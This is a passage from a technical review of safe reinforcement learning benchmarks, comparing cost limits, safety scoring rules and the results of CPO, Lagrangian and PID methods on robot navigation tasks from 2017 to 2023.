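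Ji and colleagues later adopted the limit of 25 for Safety-Gymnasium, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to the Goal and Button tasks. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 25 the "native" limit of Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues use it for all eight tasks in CRAX, including new ones such as Spider Lift, in which a many-legged robot must keep some of its legs off the ground. In some CRAX tasks, the cost grows as the robot goes deeper into a hazard or further above a permitted height, so a limit of 25 no longer corresponds to 25 unsafe steps.

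A shared cost limit makes papers easier to compare, but it can be easy to meet in one task and hard in another. In Ji and colleagues' results, plain PPO incurs 1.3 times the permitted cost when Doggo pushes a box, 1.9 times in PointGoal1 and 38 times in the ant's velocity task.

Researchers who train agents on recorded episodes use other limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* sets a cost limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym. It divides each cost by the limit and counts a policy as safe if the result is at most 1. Ji and colleagues also divide by the limit, but their limit is 25, so a normalised cost of 1 on a Safety-Gymnasium task can mean an original cost of 10 or 25.

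The formulas in the papers can also be misleading, because Ji et al. and Tomilin et al. define the constraint with discounted cost but compare undiscounted totals with a limit of 25. A reader who applied that limit to the discounted total, with a common discount factor of 0.99, would allow an agent to be unsafe 25% of the time instead of 2.5%.

### Safety Gym's three scores

Ray and colleagues measure the average return and average cost of an agent's episodes, and the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. To average results over different environments, they compare each number with the result of their own PPO agent in the same environment:

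$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}\,,\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\ J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\ J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)}\,,\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}\,.$$

Here J_r is the return, J_c the cost per episode, d the limit and ρ_c the cost rate. The constant ε, one millionth, prevents division by zero. The middle score, the normalised violation, counts only cost above the limit.

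Suppose PPO finishes with a return of 20, a cost of 65 and a cost rate of 0.06, and a constrained agent finishes with a return of 12, a cost of 33 and a cost rate of 0.045. The constrained agent's normalised return is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6, and its normalised cost rate is 0.045 ÷ 0.06 = 0.75. With a cost limit of 25, its violation is (33 − 25) ÷ (65 − 25) = 0.2. The violation is 0 for any cost at or below the limit, so being far below it in one environment can't make up for exceeding it in another.

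The violation score becomes unstable when PPO's cost is close to the limit. If PPO's cost were 26 instead of 65, the same agent would score 8 instead of 0.2, and this one environment could dominate an average over many environments.

Ray and colleagues average the scores over all 18 constrained environments or, for researchers with less computing power, over six: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. The smaller set covers every robot, task and level. But Point appears in four of the six environments, compared with a third of the full set, so struggling to walk with Doggo hurts an algorithm's average less in the smaller set.

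### Cost rate and the oscillation it hides

Suppose the first quarter of the episodes in a training run have a cost of 100 each and the rest have a cost of 20. The final policy has a cost of 20, so it meets the limit of 25. The average over the whole run is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 per episode. With 1,000 steps per episode, the cost rate is 0.04, above the target of 25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.025. Gronauer's evaluation covers only the final policy, so it would exclude the early episodes.

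Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate potentially controversial. They defend it because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, while total cost is harder to interpret and grows with the length of the run. An alternative is to count only the cost above the limit, but they argue that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, so all of it should count.

This last argument is hard to reconcile with their case for constraints, which is that further improvement no longer helps once a safety requirement is met. If a cost of 25 is safe enough, an agent with a cost of 10 shouldn't get a better safety score. Counting all the cost makes more sense for a real robot in training, because every collision can do damage.

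They admit that cost rate hides oscillation. An agent whose cost swings between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, although nobody would want to deploy the first without knowing where in the swing it is. They also warn that a longer run can average away early accidents. If the run in the example continued at a cost of 20 until it was four times as long, its cost rate would fall to exactly 0.025 and meet the target, despite just as many bad episodes as before.

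### Choosing between two policies within the limit

Suppose policy A has a normalised reward of 0.6 and uses the whole cost limit, for a normalised cost of 1.0. Policy B has a reward of 0.3 and a cost of 0.25. Both satisfy the constraint, but the published rules disagree about which is better:

| Rule | Preferred policy |
|---|---|
| Highest return within the limit (Gronauer) | A |
| Better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other (Ray and colleagues) | Neither, if A also has the higher cost rate |
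| Average reward divided by average cost (one table by Ji and colleagues) | B |
| Highest reward with a cost below 25 (Tomilin and colleagues) | B, because A is exactly at 25 |

Gronauer's rule follows from the constrained problem, in which reducing cost below the limit has no value, so it encourages researchers to let cost rise to the limit. Gronauer also uses the rule to choose the settings for each algorithm and task from a grid of candidates, each trained four times. This favours settings whose average cost happened to fall just under the limit, and some of them would probably exceed it in a new set of runs.

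Ray and colleagues also rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that doesn't. Among those that meet it, one dominates another only if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on one. This avoids having to decide how much return a lower cost rate is worth, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

The ratio of reward to cost is 0.6 for A and 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 for B. A robot that barely moves, with a reward of 0.02 and a cost of 0.01, would score 2, higher than both. A policy with a reward of 1.0 and a cost of 1.5 would score 0.67 and beat A, even though it breaks the limit.

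Ji and colleagues use the ratio only to compare their implementations of algorithms with other people's. In their main results table they highlight the highest reward within the limit, as Gronauer does, and by that rule A would rank higher. The ratio also combines ten tasks before dividing, so low costs in some can hide violations in others. Their version of CPO exceeds the limit in all four navigation tasks in the main table, but its average normalised cost over the ten tasks is 0.90.

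### What an average limit permits

A policy counts as safe under all these rules if its average cost meets the limit, even if some episodes far exceed it, as with the robot that had two routes. In an example by Tetteh and Fleming, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten, so its average cost is 10.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps every policy it runs during training within the cost limit. This protects against unsafe behavior early in training, which a final score does not measure. But the guarantee applies to each policy's expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

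An average over a few test episodes is also unreliable. Suppose a policy's true average cost is 30, with a standard deviation of 40 between episodes. The average measured over 10 episodes would fall below 25 about 35% of the time. With the 128 episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use, this would happen about 8% of the time. Rare, severe failures make the problem worse, because a short test may not include any.

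Scoring by average cost also gives no credit to stricter methods. The method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* learns which individual states can be kept safe, but the standard test for its datasets checks only the average episode cost. The paper notes that its results therefore don't establish safety in every state.

### Measuring the worst episodes

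Tetteh and Fleming propose reporting the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, a measure known as conditional value at risk. They run 100 test episodes, average the ten with the highest cost and call the policy tail-safe if that average is within the limit. In their example, the average is 100, so the policy fails.

Ray and colleagues mentioned this kind of constraint in 2019 but didn't use it in their evaluation. According to Tetteh and Fleming, a 2025 paper by McCarthy and colleagues reported results for the worst half and the worst quarter of episodes on modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Results for different fractions aren't comparable, so researchers would need to agree on one.

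Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, though not every algorithm on every task. In the nine combinations they reported, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the usual limit on average cost, with an average of 19 but a cost of 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that bad episodes are common in these tasks, but it includes only one clear case in which the average met the limit despite them.

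A stricter limit can also be too hard to meet. In PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tried several ways of penalising the worst episodes, and the return collapsed before the tail came within the limit. They had more success with two running robots. A policy whose tail average is within the limit can still have an unsafe episode, because one episode with a cost of 250 and nine with a cost of 0 also average 25.

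### Measuring violations during training

Other proposals measure how often an agent exceeds the limit while it learns. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the violation rate (the share of training episodes above the limit) and the violation magnitude (the average excess in those episodes).

*CSPO* (2026) uses the average cost in each epoch, or round of training. Its violation frequency is the share of epochs whose average cost is above the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. It also measures how many epochs an agent needs to get back under the limit and how much of its return it keeps while it recovers.

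The table applies some of these measures to three imaginary runs of 1,000 episodes with a cost limit of 25. The oscillating run switches between costs of 0 and 50 every 50 episodes, the length of one epoch.

| Measure | Steady at 25 | Oscillating between 0 and 50 | First quarter at 100, then 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final policy | 25 | 0 or 50 | 20 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
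| Violation rate | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Violation magnitude | None | 25 | 75 |
| Violation frequency in *CSPO* | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The violation rate shows oscillation that the cost rate does not. *CSPO*'s measure shows it too, but leaves out the bad start, which falls entirely within the excluded period. This exclusion is reasonable for studying whether an algorithm settles down, but unsuitable for a robot that learns among people. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues also report violations during training alongside the final scores.

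### Measuring how serious a violation is

A robot that clips the edge of a hazard and one that drives through its centre both incur a cost of 1 per step. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, adds a severity index to distinguish such cases. It scores each violation from 0, at the safety threshold, to 1, at a level the designers define in advance as severe. Safe episodes count as 0. The benchmark also reports how often a robot completes its task unsafely, which a success rate alone would not show.

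The average index equals the share of unsafe episodes multiplied by their average severity. A robot with a violation of 0.1 in half its episodes scores 0.05, and so does a robot with a violation of 1.0 in one episode out of twenty. *SafeVLA-Bench* therefore also reports the average severity of the unsafe episodes, which is 0.1 for the first robot and 1.0 for the second.

The older suites would have to record more than a 0-or-1 cost to adopt such an index, for example how far the robot went into a hazard. The worst-episode average and the training measures need no change to the environments. If researchers published the cost and return of every training and test episode in order, readers could calculate these measures and apply whichever ranking rule suits their purpose.

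## What the same algorithms did on successive benchmarks

Achiam and colleagues introduced CPO in 2017 and claimed that it stays within a cost limit better than a Lagrangian method. Researchers repeated the comparison on Safety Gym, Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium and got different results.

### CPO and its rival in 2017

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with primal-dual optimization (PDO), a Lagrangian method, on the five circle and gather tasks. They trained each algorithm with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the ant and the humanoid. CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit with the point mass and close to it with the other robots. PDO usually ended within the limit, but its cost was often well above or below the limit during training.

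Both algorithms took the same kind of cautious policy steps, so the comparison was mainly about the penalty weight ν. CPO computes the weight from scratch at every update. PDO starts from its previous weight and applies

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \nu_k+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where J_C is the current average cost, d the limit and α a learning rate. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 for α and kept 0.01, which worked better.

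In Ant-Circle, PDO's cost stayed near the limit until about update 350, some 35 million steps into training, because the ant could not yet run. Once it learned to run, the cost rose sharply. Suppose the ant now needs a penalty weight of 3 and its cost stays 20 above the limit. Each update adds 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 to the weight, so PDO needs 15 updates, or 1.5 million steps, to raise the weight from zero to 3.

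Starting with a high weight doesn't solve this. With the point mass, Achiam and colleagues also tried a starting weight of 1,000, which kept the robot safe but could greatly reduce its return. The weight was in effect a huge fixed penalty because it could fall only slowly. In Point-Circle, the cost can be at most 5 below the limit, so the weight falls by at most 0.05 per update and would take at least 20,000 updates to reach zero.

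"Constrained Policy Optimization" also reports results for TRPO trained with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50. In Ant-Circle, the ant trained with a penalty of 1 maximized reward but incurred an enormous constraint cost, while the ant trained with a penalty of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward.

The reward formula for circle suggests why the range of workable penalties is so narrow. Ignoring the failure predictor, a trained ant that runs round the circle at unit speed earns 10 per step, so its net reward is still positive after a penalty of 5. A beginner that has just strayed out of the safe strip, 4 units from the centre, earns only 0.57 at the same speed before the penalty. A penalty of 5 can therefore be too low to keep a trained ant inside the strip but high enough to stop a beginner from learning to run the circle.

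### How much the 2017 result proves

Except in Point-Gather, the 2017 learning curves plot the shaped cost, which adds the output of a learned failure predictor to the real cost. The shaped cost is never lower than the real one, so the curves don't understate CPO's cost. But they may exaggerate PDO's spike, because part of it could be predicted risk rather than real cost.

CPO also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it is too weak to matter at the settings in these experiments. For one idealised update, Achiam and colleagues prove that

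$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

δ caps the size of the update, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest average change in future cost, at any state, from using the new policy for one step before returning to the old one. With the paper's values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the last term is about 5,600 × ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 200. The guarantee therefore rules out no possible cost once ε reaches about 0.036, and the case for CPO has to rest on experiments.

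In those experiments, Achiam and colleagues tuned the setting that controls how far into the future CPO attributes costs to an action. With the ant and the humanoid, including all later costs made CPO overestimate the effect of its updates on cost and take unsafe steps. They tried three values and used 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

### The 2019 reversal

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, with three seeds each. They scaled their scores so that plain PPO gets 1 and a violation of 0 means the cost met the limit.

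| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

On this scale, CPO removed about half of TRPO's violation and TRPO-Lagrangian removed 98% of it. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it. The Lagrangian methods also had much lower cost rates, so they had an advantage earlier in training too. Ray and colleagues say their finding contradicts the 2017 result.

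Results differed widely between robots, which the averages don't show. CPO's violation was 0.353 with Point and 0.361 with Car, but 1.065 with Doggo, slightly worse than PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian kept Doggo's violation down to 0.019, but its return was only 0.054, and PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero. Both algorithms had learned to keep Doggo safe by doing very little of the task. Ordinary PPO and TRPO taught Doggo to walk and reach goals, so the difficulty was learning to walk under a constraint.

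Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's approximations and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks CPO was tested on before. That is plausible, but their experiments also differed in other ways. They dropped the failure predictor, used larger neural networks, replaced discounted limits of 0.1 to 10 with an undiscounted limit of 25, and compared CPO with different Lagrangian methods. They also tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results may not show any algorithm at its best.

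The experiments of 2022 and 2023 changed the conditions again:

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Lagrangian rivals | PDO | TRPO- and PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian, PDO | TRPO- and PPO-Lagrangian |
| Hidden layers of the policy network | 64 and 32 | 256 and 256 | 64 and 64 | 64 and 64, or 256 and 256 |
| Full-length episodes per update | 50 to 3,333 | 30 or 60 | 64 or 128 | 20 in most tasks |

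The last row matters because CPO estimates the current cost from one batch of episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of their average is 2.8 with 200 episodes, as in the 2017 Ant-Circle runs, 7.3 with 30, and 8.9 with 20. But this noise should put CPO below the limit about as often as above it, so it can't by itself explain costs that stay far too high.

### Equal on the limit in 2022

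Gronauer reports that TRPO-Lagrangian did best in 10 of the 16 tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, but that ranking mostly reflects return. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each finished within the limit in 13 tasks. CPO's worst result was 21% over the limit, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 60% over. In two of TRPO-Lagrangian's ten wins, another algorithm within the limit had the same return to two decimal places.

Gronauer averaged results over four seeds for each setting. He attributes CPO's better performance partly to the gradual reduction of random noise in the robot's commands. A robot moving along the edge of a safe area will sometimes cross it because of a random command. As the noise shrinks, these crossings become rarer even if the policy doesn't improve, so CPO could then meet the limit without the failure predictor.

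Smaller updates may have helped CPO as much. The cap on each CPO update, δ, was 0.01 in 2017, but Gronauer tried only values between 0.0001 and 0.001 for CPO, while allowing the larger cap for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO's predictions are more accurate for small changes, so smaller updates should make it miss the limit by less. They also slow learning, which could explain why CPO's returns were so low.

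Ant-Circle is the best task for comparing the algorithms over the years, although its rewards, boundaries and ant models differ across benchmarks. Safety Gym has no benchmark version of it, so the comparison has no results for 2019.

| Year | CPO | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cost close to the limit | PDO's cost spikes once the ant can run |
| 2022 | 33% of TRPO's return, cost 0.98 times the limit | TRPO-Lagrangian: 74% of TRPO's return, cost 0.97 times the limit |
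| 2023 | 47% of PPO's return, cost 1.07 times the limit | TRPO-Lagrangian: 65% of PPO's return, cost 1.05 times the limit |

CPO thus again finished near the limit in Ant-Circle on two later suites, but TRPO-Lagrangian finished just as near and earned far more reward. Gronauer also ran PDO on Ant-Circle, and it ended at 0.92 times the limit with 73% of TRPO's return. This is consistent with the 2017 finding, because PDO had usually met the limit by the end in 2017 too, and Gronauer's score excludes earlier spikes.

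### Why gather favoured CPO

CPO met the limit in all four of Gronauer's gather tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by 9% with the ball and 35% with the car. The car's overshoot was only about one extra bomb in 14 episodes. With the ant, all the constrained algorithms performed poorly, and even the best, CPO, got only 14% of TRPO's return.

The way TRPO-Lagrangian adjusts its penalty weight probably hurts it here. In Gronauer's version, the weight changes in proportion to the excess cost. Even TRPO exceeds the car's limit by only 0.76 bombs per episode, so at 0.1, the highest learning rate Gronauer tried, the weight would rise by less than 0.08 per update.

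PDO met the limit in all four gather tasks. Gronauer adjusted its penalty weight with Adam, a standard optimizer that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, which here is the excess over the limit. The weight therefore moves at a similar speed whether the excess is half a bomb or 200 unsafe steps. This helps in gather but should hurt in Run, where TRPO exceeds the limit by 207 with the ball. Adam would add about 0.1 to the weight in one update there, compared with about 20 under the proportional rule.

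PDO exceeded the limit in Run with the ball, the car and the drone. The explanation fits the ball and the car well, because their training lasted only 100 and 200 updates. It fits the drone less well, because PDO still finished at 5.7 times the limit after 500 updates. Gronauer also found that the cost oscillated more when TRPO-Lagrangian used Adam. So two researchers could report different results for "the Lagrangian method" just because they used different optimizers.

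### Three versions of CPO on the same tasks

Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the same Safety-Gymnasium tasks: their own, the one OpenAI released with Safety Gym, and Gronauer's. The table gives the final cost in the navigation tasks as a multiple of the limit. The averages are over all four tasks.

| Code | CarButton1 | CarGoal1 | PointButton1 | PointGoal1 | CPO average | TRPO-Lagrangian average |
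|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.52 | 1.09 |
| OpenAI | 3.65 | 2.49 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 2.79 | 0.92 |
| Gronauer | 3.30 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.05 | 2.46 | 0.78 |

All 12 CPO results exceed the limit, and CPO has a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian in every task with every version. These results are the clearest support for the 2019 finding because they do not depend on one group's code. But CPO's cost differs between versions by up to a factor of two. In CarButton1, a new method with a cost of twice the limit would look safer than OpenAI's CPO but less safe than Ji and colleagues' version.

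The gap between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian almost disappears when Ji and colleagues' code runs on more tasks. On their 20 level-1 navigation tasks, each algorithm met the cost limit in eight, and their average costs were 1.32 and 1.23 times the limit, respectively. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 14.

In 2019, Doggo was the robot on which CPO performed worst. This also changed in the later DoggoGoal1 results, where CPO finished at half the limit with 30% of PPO's return, ahead of TRPO-Lagrangian's 18%.

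Ji and colleagues also found that CPO's cost stayed closer to the limit during training, while PPO-Lagrangian's spent more time both far above and far below it. Later benchmarks have therefore supported the 2017 claim that CPO is steadier more than the claim that it satisfies the constraint.

### Which explanation fits best

Task difficulty clearly affects whether an algorithm meets the limit, but it can't be the only factor. The three versions of CPO met the limit in 14 of 18 results on the velocity tasks, where the ground is the same in every episode, and in none on the four navigation tasks, where hazards and buttons move between episodes. Yet OpenAI's and Gronauer's versions of TRPO-Lagrangian met it in seven of eight results on those same navigation tasks.

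A difference in how the algorithms correct excess cost could explain this. Suppose CPO always underestimates the cost by 15 unsafe steps. An update meant to bring the cost to 25 then results in 40. The next update aims for a reduction of 15, makes the same error and results in 40 again. Because CPO computes the penalty from scratch at each update, it doesn't correct for the repeated error. A Lagrangian method would raise the penalty weight after every batch with a cost of 40 until the cost came down. Its corrections may be late and too strong, but they don't depend on accurate predictions.

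The missing failure predictor probably explains only a small part of CPO's decline, because CPO still nearly satisfied the constraint in the 2017 test without it. But that test didn't include anything like Safety Gym, where a warning several steps before a hazard might be more useful.

The quality of the code affects how far CPO exceeds the limit, but none of the three versions keeps it within the limit on the four navigation tasks. The effects of noise and tuning are harder to separate, because Gronauer both reduced the noise and chose settings for each task. No single setting worked across all 16 tasks. When Ji and colleagues later ran Gronauer's code on their own suite, it averaged 2.46 times the limit, so CPO's success in 2022 did not automatically carry over.

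The effect is therefore most likely due to task difficulty combined with CPO's reliance on predictions, with tuning an important influence on its size.

### PID Lagrangian methods

Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the CPO and Safety Gym papers. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), he recounts that the 2019 Safety Gym results revealed CPO's limits and inspired him to move in a different direction. Adam Stooke, Achiam and Pieter Abbeel published the resulting PID Lagrangian methods in 2020. Ji and colleagues included one of these methods, CPPO-PID, in SafePO.

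Achiam reports that this small change to the Lagrangian method made training on Safety Gym significantly more stable and less sensitive to settings. Letting the penalty respond to the current violation reduced the oscillation of cost and return in DoggoButton1, and letting it respond to the trend in cost could prevent the cost from overshooting its limit. Some of these tests raised the cost limit from the usual 25 to 50 in CarButton1 and 200 in DoggoButton1. The tests show that the change improved control of the cost, but they don't show that Doggo could do the task at the standard limit.

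Later results are mixed. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for the OmniSafe library of constrained algorithms, covers eight Goal and Button tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The limit is 25, and each agent trained for 10 million steps.

| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | Average cost over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0 | 40.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 32.6 |
| PPO with PID | 2 | 30.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 28.7 |
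| TRPO with PID | 4 | 24.0 |

PID control reduced the average cost with both PPO and TRPO, though PPO met the limit in one task fewer. Ji and colleagues likewise found that their PID method, CPPO-PID, spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian. But it finished within the limit in 9 of their 20 level 1 navigation tasks, compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian. They used the same PID settings throughout, so tuning them for each task might narrow the gap.

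OmniSafe also provides evidence that CPO can consistently violate the constraint. In PointButton1, its mean cost was 40.0 with a standard deviation of 4.5. PPO-Lagrangian satisfied the constraint on average, with a mean cost of 20.8, but its cost varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35.8.

### The tasks that remain hard

OmniSafe's results show how much reward an agent has to give up in each task. The table's third column gives the highest reward that any of 14 constrained algorithms earned with an average cost of at most 25. These algorithms run full episodes. The last column gives the better result from two methods that end an episode once the agent has used up its allowed cost.

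| Task | TRPO, ignoring cost | Best within the limit | Best with early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.2 | 19.2 | 16.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 36.6 | 18.7 | 22.1 |
| PointButton1 | 30.6 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| PointButton2 | 28.8 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| CarGoal2 | 32.2 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| PointGoal2 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| CarButton1 | 22.0 | −0.3 | 4.5 |
| CarButton2 | 20.5 | −1.0 | 5.1 |

A constrained agent can earn between half and 71% of TRPO's reward in the two easier Goal tasks, but at most 15% in the others. In the two Car Button tasks, the best full-episode agents have negative rewards, so a car that stayed still would have earned more. The level 2 Goal tasks have more hazards than the level 1 tasks and also have vases that produce cost. The Button tasks add gremlins and wrong buttons.

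Early termination appears to work best in the six hardest tasks, but its cost is often exactly 25, with no variation, because the episode stops there. The robot hasn't learned to work safely for 1,000 steps, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other algorithms.

The better early-termination agent has still learned something, since it earns 4.5 in CarButton1. TRPO earns 22.0 there at a cost of 343, so at that rate it would earn about 1.6 by the time its cost reached 25. Stopping the episode is a reasonable safeguard if a real robot can simply switch off, but not if it is carrying something or moving at speed.
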